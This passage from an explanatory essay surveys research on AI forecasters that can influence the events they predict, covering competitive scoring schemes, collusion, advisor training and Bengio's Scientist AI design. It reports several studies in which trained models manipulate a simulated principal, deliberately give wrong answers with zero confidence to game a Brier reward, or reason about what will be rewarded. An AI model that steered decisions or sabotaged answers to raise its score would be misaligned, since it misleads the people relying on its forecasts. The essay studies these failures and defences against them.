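Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random weights, set the true probability of each outcome after each action. The simulated principal had randomly generated preferences and believed the more favourable forecast. It chose better-looking actions more often, but every action had some chance of being chosen.

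The forecasting networks learned by gradient descent on the logarithmic score. Hudson let the gradient run through the principal's decision, so that training directly rewarded a network for influencing the choice. The first experiment compared three kinds of training:

- The baseline network trained on its own score alone.
- In the "exact" version, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts.
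- In the dropout version, the network made two slightly different forecasts, with different parts of it randomly switched off each time, and each forecast competed against the other.

Hudson measured accuracy in two ways, first weighting each action by how likely the principal was to take it, and then weighting all actions equally. The baseline network did best on the first measure, because it steered the principal towards actions that were easy to predict. On the second measure, it improved at first and then became sharply worse, at about the time the principal's results stopped improving. With both competitive versions, accuracy on both measures and the principal's results kept improving. The differences between the baseline and each competitive version were statistically significant.

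The baseline network's manipulation reinforced itself. Once its forecast for an action was inaccurate, training pushed it to keep the principal away from that action. Training also discouraged it from correcting the forecast if the correction would make the principal choose the action more often.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate and tried three ways of training the manipulation out of them. Two were the competitive versions, and the third removed the reward for influencing the decision, much as if the network were learning from historical data. The exact competitive version worked about as well as the third method. This is expected because the reward for influencing the choice is proportional to the gap between the two scores, which is zero when the forecasts are identical.

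The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further, and led to more accurate forecasts and better results for the principal. Its advantage was statistically significant over simply removing the reward, but not over the exact version. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that competitive training can eliminate manipulation already learned.

The main findings changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors, trained the networks on historical data first, or let the principal choose only among actions with above-median expected results. The last variation matters most for the theory because the main theorem is about a principal who always takes the best action, whereas in the main experiments every action had some chance of being taken.

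The experiments show that the incentive works on networks that learn to manipulate through gradient descent. They are weaker evidence about a capable AI system that plans its forecasts, because these networks could influence the world only through eight sets of probabilities.

### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose solar has a 50 per cent chance of profit and wind has 40, but one forecaster mistakenly believes that wind has only 10. The better-informed rival can claim 51 per cent for wind. The company then takes wind, and its chance of profit falls by ten percentage points. Under the quadratic score, the rival expects to earn about 0.16, compared with zero for an honest report. When forecasters know different things, each gains by steering the principal towards the actions on which the others are most mistaken.

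Hudson's closing report, on the Manifund research-funding page *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, lists private information as the one result Hudson had hoped for and did not get. After working on the problem extensively, Hudson thought a solution was unlikely to exist without unrealistic further assumptions. Hudson also reports that giving the forecasters different information made no difference in the toy model. But the dropout version's forecasts differ at random, which is unlike facing a rival who is always worse informed about wind.

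Private information also affects whether forecasters would agree to compete. *Bounded Rationality in Wagering Mechanisms*, by Pennock, Syrgkanis and Vaughan, studies the same payment when each forecaster can decline to take part. Everyone who joins expects to gain, but the gains and losses add up to zero, so at least one forecaster must be too optimistic. If all the forecasters were fully rational and shared the same prior beliefs, each would take a rival's willingness to bet as a sign that the rival knew more, and nobody would join. Pennock and colleagues find that some will join if each believes it reasons one step further than the rest. But when the decision to join does not depend on what a forecaster has learned, participation falls towards zero as the forecasters reason more deeply.

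Developers of AI systems don't have this problem, since they can make a model compete. They can also give both forecasters the same information by using one model for both, as Hudson's dropout version does, which avoids training a second. The two copies will then share any mistaken beliefs, so neither will correct the other, and the principal will get the action that is best according to the model's beliefs.

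Copies may also reason about each other. A model does best by being honest if it treats its copy's forecast as fixed. But if it expects the copy to give the same answer it does, it will expect a score of zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no reason to tell the truth. Hudson's training method treats the rival's forecast as fixed at each step, which rewards the first way of thinking but doesn't guarantee that a more capable model will adopt it.

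### Collusion and outside stakes

Forecasters who can share money may be able to profit by coordinating false reports. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three people who put the chance of rain at 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The principal pays each of them up to $1, using a quadratic score. If all three report 40 per cent, together they earn eight cents more than if they had reported honestly, whether or not it rains.

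Paying forecasters relative to each other doesn't prevent this if someone is left out of the deal. Under Hudson's payment, the three would still gain nearly three cents between them at the expense of a fourth forecaster outside the deal. If only two forecasters compete, their combined pay is always zero, so they can't gain jointly from a deal.

Some truthful payment rules prevent this kind of profit, at least for events that the forecasts can't affect. Freeman and colleagues designed one for forecasts that stay away from 0 and 100 per cent, but with five forecasters reporting between 10 and 90 per cent, the payments might have to be as large as 10¹³. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, later proved that a truthful rule can prevent such profits completely.

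None of this helps if the forecasters want a particular decision. In the earlier example with the logarithmic score, solar has a 50 per cent chance and wind 25. A forecaster with a turbine business can get wind chosen by claiming that its chance is just over 50 per cent, even if the rival is honest. This lowers the forecaster's expected pay by about 0.13, so it is worth doing if the business would gain more than that. The company would see that the two forecasts for wind disagree, but under the rule it must believe the higher one.

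If both forecasters own turbine businesses, they can hide the lie better. Both say that solar's chance is just under 25 per cent and tell the truth about wind. The company chooses wind, the forecasts for wind agree, and neither forecaster loses anything. A forecaster who reported solar honestly instead would earn about 0.14, so a stake larger than that is enough to keep each of them lying, even without an agreement. Boutilier's deduction would remove the incentive to lie in both cases, if the company knew the size of each stake.

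### Changing the event in secret

Competition also changes what a forecaster can gain by interfering with a project. Suppose a wind farm has a 90 per cent chance of profit. Under an ordinary quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster that secretly made the farm certain to fail, and forecast failure, would raise its expected score by 0.18. Making the farm certain to succeed, and forecasting success, would raise it by the same amount.

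Against a rival that still reports 90 per cent, making the farm succeed gains the forecaster only 0.02, but making it fail gains 1.62. If the rival could foresee the interference, it would adjust its forecast and the gain would disappear. Hudson's payment therefore removes the reward for making events predictable to everyone, but increases the reward for causing outcomes the rival doesn't expect. It suits forecasters who can only forecast, or whose rivals can observe everything they do.

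### Comparison with markets and outcome shares

Caspar Oesterheld, whose work with Conitzer covers outcome shares, sees the scheme as essentially one of Hanson's decision markets, except that nobody subsidises it and the principal believes the more favourable forecast. Without a subsidy for correcting an opening forecast, forecasters with the same beliefs have no reason to favour the option whose opening forecast was most wrong.

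Oesterheld also asked what the scheme offers beyond a simpler arrangement with two advisors. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result, and the other forecasts that action's results and is rewarded according to a proper scoring rule. This arrangement works even if the two advisors have different beliefs.

Hudson objects that outcome shares require the principal to put a value on results, which is often difficult, and that the results may change what the principal values or can report. Oesterheld replies that the principal can wait and judge the one result it gets, and he expects people to do this more reliably than they compare forecasts.

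He did identify one clear advantage of competing forecasters: they can serve a principal who cares about the whole range of outcomes, such as a company that would accept a lower average profit to keep the risk of bankruptcy below 1 per cent. Apart from some special cases, giving the advisor a share of the outcome works only if the principal wants the highest average result.

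## What models trained on accuracy or outcomes learn

The theory behind scoring rules, outcome shares and rival forecasters assumes that an advisor works out which report will earn the highest reward and then gives it. That may be roughly true of an engineer paid in money. For an AI model, the reward is a score that a training program uses to adjust the model, making outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained model may aim for a high score, or it may just have habits that scored well. It can be hard to tell which until the model meets a situation that training did not cover.

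*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines three terms for describing a learner's incentives. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. Theorems about payment schemes establish which incentives are present, but experiments are needed to find out which ones a trained model pursues.

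### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well and added a Brier penalty:

reward = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model earns most by stating p, and its average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and an honest confidence.

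The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed at least one of the needed paragraphs to give the model good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table gives the average gap, first on HotpotQA and then on six datasets that the model was not trained on.

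| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness got 37 per cent of the answers wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had given every answer with full confidence. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was again nearly unchanged.

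Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to think about its uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip that step, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

Good calibration is a weaker property than honesty, though. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 62 per cent would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but its confidence would not help the user decide which answers to trust. Given one right and one wrong answer, the Brier-trained model was more confident in the right one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On unfamiliar datasets its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and when it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100 per cent.

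The correct answers to these questions were fixed in advance, so nothing the model wrote could change them. The experiments therefore support the ordinary theory of proper scoring, which assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts.

### Models that learned to be wrong

A model chooses its own answer, so it can make sure that the answer is wrong. If the Brier score is the only reward, the model benefits from doing so. When an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, an honest forecast receives an average reward of −0.24, while nonsense with a stated confidence of zero receives 0, the highest reward available. This is the familiar reason why an advisor rewarded for accuracy would prefer a predictable failure to an uncertain success.

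A reward for correctness outweighs this only if it is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. The next table shows the average reward for reporting confidence honestly under three schemes.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and double Brier | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
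| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.16 |

If the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the reward for correctness, the model scores higher by giving up on any question where its chance of being right is below one half. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that the combination is safe only if the weight on the Brier term is no larger than the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score is riskier because, even at equal weight, it makes giving up worthwhile whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65 per cent.

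They then trained small language models under these rewards. The figures below show the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
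| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When trained on only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score, the model got at most three answers in 10,000 right in any question group on any of the four datasets. With the double penalty, it lost the largest share of its correct answers on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of its responses were "Unknown", with a confidence of zero.

This is direct evidence that training a language model only for accurate forecasts can lead it to make an event predictable in a way that harms the principal. The model didn't have to plan this, because wrong answers with low confidence scored well and training made them more common. The model influenced the event through its answer rather than its forecast, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if people acted on its forecasts.

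The same incentive did not always have an effect. On DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, the double penalty cut accuracy from between 39 and 53 per cent to almost zero. On another collection, BigMath, it made hardly any difference. Accuracy on BigMath's hard problems was 31.9 per cent, compared with 32.3 under the correctness reward. A model that gets a third of the problems right must have a less than even chance on many of them, so the incentive to give up was present on BigMath too. In the vocabulary of Krueger and colleagues, the model pursued that incentive only on DeepMath-103K.

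Trained models depart from the theory in a second way. An advisor that maximises its expected reward gives the same honest forecast under every strictly proper score. Tan and colleagues compared several such scores, each combined with a safe reward for correctness, and found that the models' errors depended on the shape of the score. Models were more overconfident when the score penalised overconfidence lightly, and one reward that is safe in theory cut accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems from 53 to 33 per cent. Training brings a model close to the highest-reward behaviour at most, and the penalties for small errors determine whether it ends up overconfident or underconfident.

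A principal can avoid the conflict by using separate models to answer questions and to forecast whether the answers are right, as Damani and colleagues did. The forecasting model can't influence the answers, so it can't make them wrong, and its developers can safely reward it for accuracy alone. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, close to the 0.03 of a single model that did both jobs, but running two models takes more compute.

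### Advisors rewarded for another model's success

Companies sell access to the strongest language models without letting customers retrain them. Some researchers have therefore trained small models to advise the large ones, rewarding each small model according to how well the large one does. This is close to paying an advisor a share of the result.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of outcome rewards on tax returns. A large model, GPT-4.1 mini, made a first attempt at each return, the advisor commented on it, and the large model then gave a final figure. The advisor received a reward of 1 if that figure was correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8 per cent of the time alone, 52.0 per cent with an untrained advisor and 76.8 per cent with a trained one. The trained advisor also raised the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from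 67.2 to 85.6 per cent, although it had not trained with that model. The dataset was small, with 75 returns for training and 25 for testing.

Their programming experiment shows that it matters which results the reward measures. Without advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 61.2 per cent of the software problems and took 19.1 steps on average. With an untrained advisor told to save steps, it averaged 13.7 steps but fixed 52.6 per cent of the problems. After the advisor was trained with a reward that counted both speed and success, Gemini averaged 14.4 steps and again fixed 61.2 per cent.

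*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisor that comments while another model works on a task. During training, a program stops the working model at a random step, and the advisor writes 16 comments. The working model continues from that step separately with each comment. Training then makes the advisor more likely to write the comments that led to success more often than the average of the 16.

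This method tests even advice that a real principal would have had to reject, because the developers can return to the same moment and try every recommendation. The developers can therefore expose a false claim about an option without a decision market's random choices or a second forecaster.

On questions that required combining several passages, the trained advisor raised the working model's success rate from 21.6 to 46.9 per cent, while the same advisor before training raised it to 23.3 per cent. In a text-based game about household tasks, a second advisor raised success from 23.8 to 49.7 per cent. The benefit did not always carry over to other tasks. An advisor trained on supplied passages lowered a larger model's success at web research from 48.8 to 44.5 per cent, while one trained on Wikipedia searches left it about the same.

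Polezhaev and colleagues point out that on a one-step task, the advisor with the highest reward might be one that solves the task itself and tells the model it advises to copy the answer. A reward based on results cannot distinguish this from helpful guidance. A principal who only wants the right answer may not mind, but one who hoped to weigh the advice and make the decision would no longer be making it.

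These experiments are good evidence that rewarding outcomes can improve recommendations. They provide little evidence about bias, because none of the advisors had anything to gain from a worse result. A program could also check the tasks' outcomes within minutes, which is rarely possible for an investment.

### Rewarding agreement with a better-informed teacher

Running the advised model thousands of times is expensive, so a developer might instead work out afterwards what the best advice would have been and reward the advisor for giving it. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) did this for an AI agent that researches financial questions, where each run took about four minutes and cost about a dollar.

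The agent first tried four strategies on each of 1,819 training questions. A teacher model that could see the graded results then wrote the advice that would have helped most, including the best strategy, the sources to consult and points to watch for. A small advisor learned to imitate this advice while seeing only the question. The agent met 56.6 per cent of the grading criteria on a public benchmark with the advisor's help and 52.9 per cent without it.

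Koyluoglu then tried to improve the advisor further by rewarding it for matching the teacher's advice. The choice of strategy counted for 40 per cent of the reward, and good but not ideal choices earned partial credit. If the four strategies had scored 80, 70, 60 and 40 per cent on a question, choosing the second earned three-quarters of the credit. The average reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 during training, but the advisor had learned to recommend the same strategy, extracting figures from tables in company filings, for almost every question. That strategy was usually decent, and the advisor could earn 67 per cent of the available credit by choosing it every time, without understanding the question.

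A second attempt rewarded only the exact strategy and penalised the advisor for moving too far from its starting point. This kept the strategies varied, and the advice matched the teacher's more closely on the training questions. On new questions, the advisor was no better at picking the strategy, and the agent using its advice met 58.4 per cent of the benchmark's essential criteria, down from 59.9. That drop comes from a single run and may be chance, but the agent did not improve as the reward rose.

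Part of the explanation is that an advisor can learn to give the same advice as its teacher without helping the agent. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for flights competently but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. After a failed booking, a teacher might suggest both a more detailed search and a proper check of the number. Only the second would help. Learning the first can also do harm, because the advisor uses the same parameters for all its advice, so a change made for one situation affects the others.

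The paper's model has two possible pieces of advice. The teacher recommends the better one 80 per cent of the time when advice matters, and is neutral when it makes no difference. If the advisor learns equally from both kinds of correction, it ends up giving the better advice only two-thirds of the time. Discarding more of the corrections from situations where advice makes no difference moves it closer to 80 per cent.

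In the experiments, the advisor learned from task results and from only those corrections where its earlier advice seemed to have affected what the agent did. On a tool-use benchmark, this beat learning from results alone by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points. It also beat learning from an equal number of randomly chosen corrections, so the improvement did not come simply from using fewer corrections.

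### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Many outcomes can't be graded automatically, so developers ask people to rate a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters usually judge an answer as soon as they read it, so a client may give a high rating to a confident promise that a wind farm will be profitable, even if the farm later loses money.

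*RLHS* (2025) describes a way to delay the judgement without waiting for real events. The rater scores the advice after seeing a simulation of what might happen if the client followed it. The researchers compared this with immediate ratings on three tasks, with a model acting as a consultant, and also ran experiments with people. Training on the delayed ratings made the advice significantly more useful to clients, and their satisfaction remained high. There was also some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another.

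This supports judging advice after seeing its results, at least when first impressions are a poor guide to its value. But the results are simulated, so the advisor learns to give advice that does well in the simulation. If the simulation leaves out the noise of the turbines, the rater will not penalize the advisor for it. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture decisions whose effects unfold over many stages.

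### Learners that change their own future data

None of these studies tested whether a trained model would influence events to get easier questions. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with very simple learners that were supposed to maximize only their current score. In each test, a learner could give up some of that score to raise its future scores, and it failed if it did.

In the first test, the learner predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would become perfectly predictable in the next round. That false prediction would add at least 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error in the current round but reduce its error in the next.

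The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the learner played against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting in any round earns half a point more in that round than cooperating, so a learner that maximizes only its current-round reward should defect every time. But always defecting earns −0.5 per round, less than the 0 from always cooperating.

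Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods passed both tests. They often failed once the researchers added population-based training, even though the reward stayed the same. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had acted in ways that benefited them later had better scores when the selection took place, so their copies took over. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common.

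Selection after every round still favoured cooperation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and is therefore receiving the benefit of that earlier move. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, could also overvalue cooperation without any selection. When a learner mostly repeats its previous move, cooperation mostly earns 0 and defection mostly earns −0.5. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

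Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefited from its investment. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

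Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommended news articles and was scored on how well it predicted users' clicks. Users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and those who disliked the selection used the service less. With population-based training, the network's accuracy improved faster, but its users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner. Above about 60 per cent accuracy, it caused more change in its users than an ordinarily trained network of the same accuracy.

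The simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the effect is on a real news site. But it shows that changing only the training method can turn a predictor that ignores its influence on users into one that exploits it.

### Training methods that settle on honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues show that predictors can settle on a fixed point when each training step treats the outcome as given. This happens for the same reason that ordinary training passed these tests.

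The simplest such method is repeated retraining. The developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event then happens, trains the model to predict that figure, and publishes again. The wind farm's chance of profit is 0.42 + 0.3p after a forecast of p, so a first forecast of 0.5 leads to a true chance of 0.57. Publishing 0.57 raises the chance to 0.591, and the next round raises it to 0.597. The forecasts approach 0.6, the only forecast that equals the chance it produces. An advisor that chose the forecast with the highest expected reward would announce 0.675.

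Each round shrinks the remaining error to 30 per cent of its size, because a one-point change in the forecast changes the true chance by 0.3 points. If people reacted against the forecast, so that a one-point rise lowered the true chance by 1.2 points, each round would make the error larger. The developer could still reach the honest forecast by moving the forecast only part of the way each round.

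Gradient descent makes such partial moves. Under the quadratic score, a training step that treats the true chance f(p) as given pushes the forecast in proportion to

4(f(p) − p),

which is zero exactly when the forecast is honest. A step that also counted the forecast's effect on the event would add f′(p)(4p − 2). At the honest forecast of 0.6, this extra term is 0.12, so training would push the forecast upwards. It would stop at 0.675, where the two terms are −0.21 and 0.21.

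Supervised learning leaves out the extra term, but reinforcement learning can include it unintentionally. Suppose a model publishes forecasts for thousands of similar wind farms, and training strengthens whichever forecasts earned the highest scores. Farms with a forecast of 0.675 make a profit slightly more often because of the forecast, and training rewards the forecast for that effect. A Brier reward like the one Damani and colleagues used would do this if the forecasts could influence the events. The developers could prevent it by having the model write several forecasts for each farm, publishing one, and scoring them all on the same result. No forecast would then gain an advantage over the others by changing that result.

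### Four routes back to steering

A model may learn to exploit its forecasts' influence even when no training step takes that influence into account. Hudson lists four ways this could happen, three of which appeared in the discussion of the intensive-care unit: search, selection and generalisation from historical data.

A model may search for the best-scoring forecast because its developers built it to or because it learned to. Such a model could choose forecasts that influence the outcome even if training never directly rewarded influence.

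Economic competition can select for self-fulfilling forecasts, as population-based training can. If customers prefer the forecasting service with the best record, a service whose forecasts tend to bring about what they predict will win business from an equally well-informed competitor, even if nobody at either company intends this.

Generalisation is a risk because, on historical records, the most accurate forecast is also the one that scores best. Training on these records therefore does not determine whether the model learns to give the most accurate forecast or the one that will score best.

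Fourth, developers may one day build powerful models by some process other than gradual updates, and the results about gradient descent would not apply to those models.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues directly demonstrate only one of these routes, selection, and they do so in small learners. Hudson's toy networks learned to manipulate the principal, but Hudson deliberately included the effect of their forecasts on the decision in their training.

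### Models that reason about what will be rewarded

The search route becomes more plausible if a model reasons about how it will be scored. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming and observed it in some scenarios late in reinforcement learning meant to improve a model's abilities. The reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was in training or in a test.

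A model can also be wrong about what is rewarded. OpenAI gives the example of a test where the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may recognise that the test measures its alignment and still conclude that it will score well by following every instruction. Similarly, a proper scoring rule gives an advisor a reason to be honest only if the advisor understands the rule. An advisor that thinks its graders like confident forecasts may exaggerate even when the rule penalises exaggeration, at least until training corrects this.

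*training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a model's ability to explain what an action would cause from how much that knowledge affects its choices. A model might be able to explain that forecasting a bank run can start one, yet make the forecast without taking this into account. According to the post, models do sometimes act based on how their behaviour will affect later versions of themselves. That would be a kind of steering in which the event is the model's own training. A model that can reason this way could also work out how readers will respond to a prediction, though this is not evidence that models shade their forecasts.

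In none of these experiments did a current language model forecast events that its own forecasts could change. The language models answered fixed questions or advised other models, and the learning systems that could change their own data were far simpler. Researchers could test this directly by showing a model's forecasts to simulated readers whose reactions they had chosen. They would then know the honest forecast and could compare it with the one the model learned to give.

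The choice of test event would matter a great deal, because a model that stayed honest about the wind farm could easily exaggerate about a bank run. At the wind farm, exaggerating raises the average score by only 0.0045, while luck moves individual scores by much more. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 30,000 scored forecasts of 0.6 and as many of 0.675, so a model might well stay honest simply because the incentive was too small to learn. In the bank-run example, replacing an honest forecast of 60 per cent with a forecast that a run is certain raises the average score from 0.52 to 0.89.

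## Training a predictor with no reward for consequences

Every scheme so far rewards the advisor for something that happens after it answers, though the counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which learns only from records that were complete before training began, so nothing that follows from its answers can change its score. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the paper's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI.

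The design is a response to implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a model's developers never specified. Its designers think language models acquire this agency by imitating text that reflects human drives, and then by earning rewards for answers that people approve of. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

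### From documents to forecasts

The first step is to prepare the data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go into the dataset as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of who said what, where and when. For example, when the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records only that the society made the claim there.

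The predictor then has to treat the truth of each claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Suppose the dataset records that the engineer with the turbine business said a wind farm would make a profit. Suppose also that half of all such farms make a profit, and that engineers with a stake predict one for 90 per cent of the farms that do and 60 per cent of those that don't. The engineer's claim raises the chance of a profit from 50 per cent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent, whereas a model that imitated engineers would just repeat the claim.

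This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, and the training target extends it to every question the predictor can receive. The target is the Bayesian posterior,

P(y | x, D),

which is the probability of statement y given the context x and the whole dataset D. It starts from a prior, a set of initial probabilities that favours simpler explanations of how the world works. The training loss is zero only if the predictor gives exactly the posterior probability for every question. No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so the predictor approximates it. It can improve an estimate with the help of a second component, the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof. The predictor judges how likely these are and averages over them.

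Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend on the prior, the data and the computation, not on the consequences of giving them. Answers that are honest in this sense can still be wrong.

Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The rule covers the loss, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. That choice matters because selection alone made learners exploit their influence in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

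The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. If the company asks how likely a profit would be after announcing a forecast of 67.5 per cent, the honest answer is 62.25 per cent. Unlike the engineer paid by the quadratic score, the predictor is not scored after an announcement, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

The last part is a guardrail, run by a separate program called the scaffold, which selects the answers to release. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55 per cent chance of working, but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

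The scaffold compares the two risks by their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 10 to 25 per cent. The guardrail is designed to take consequences into account, but it uses a written rule that people can audit, and its decisions don't feed back into training.

### What consequence-invariance means

The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. A relabelling σ swaps possible futures for one another while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Exchanging heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin is an example. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

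Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the futures does not affect how it moves from one version of the predictor to the next:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν is the probability of the move. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has the first property. They require only the second during training, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

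In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. If the predictor announces a chance between 25 and 75 per cent that the marker will move right, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. The predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +5 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right.

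A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this. Swapping left and right is a valid relabelling here, so a predictor that announces 75 per cent at +3 must announce 25 per cent at −3, and that announcement pushes the marker away from +5. The predictor could still drive the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place.

The protection therefore depends on which symmetries exist. A number line has an obvious one, but a relabelling that turned a bank's survival into its collapse would have to preserve everything else about how the world works. Bengio and colleagues leave open how many useful symmetries a realistic case would have. They also say the property is hard to verify from a model's behaviour, and they hope developers can build it into the training objective.

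### The safety bound

A predictor that matched the posterior would have no goals, but training may never reach the posterior and could produce something dangerous along the way. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The posterior supplies the estimates of harm. At every step of training,

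chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All the predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because a limit that holds in every group also holds for the average over the groups. It is harder to show that R and C are small.

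The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

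The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A single false belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the share would then be 1 per cent. An appendix also acknowledges that the rarity argument can fail if the dangerous errors barely increase the training loss.

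The argument for a small C is that dangerous predictors are rare, so training is unlikely to find one without a signal that leads towards them, and consequence-invariant training provides no such signal. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for instance if they shared some feature that made them easier to reach. The argument is a good reason to expect that training won't select for harm, but it doesn't provide a number for C.

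Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

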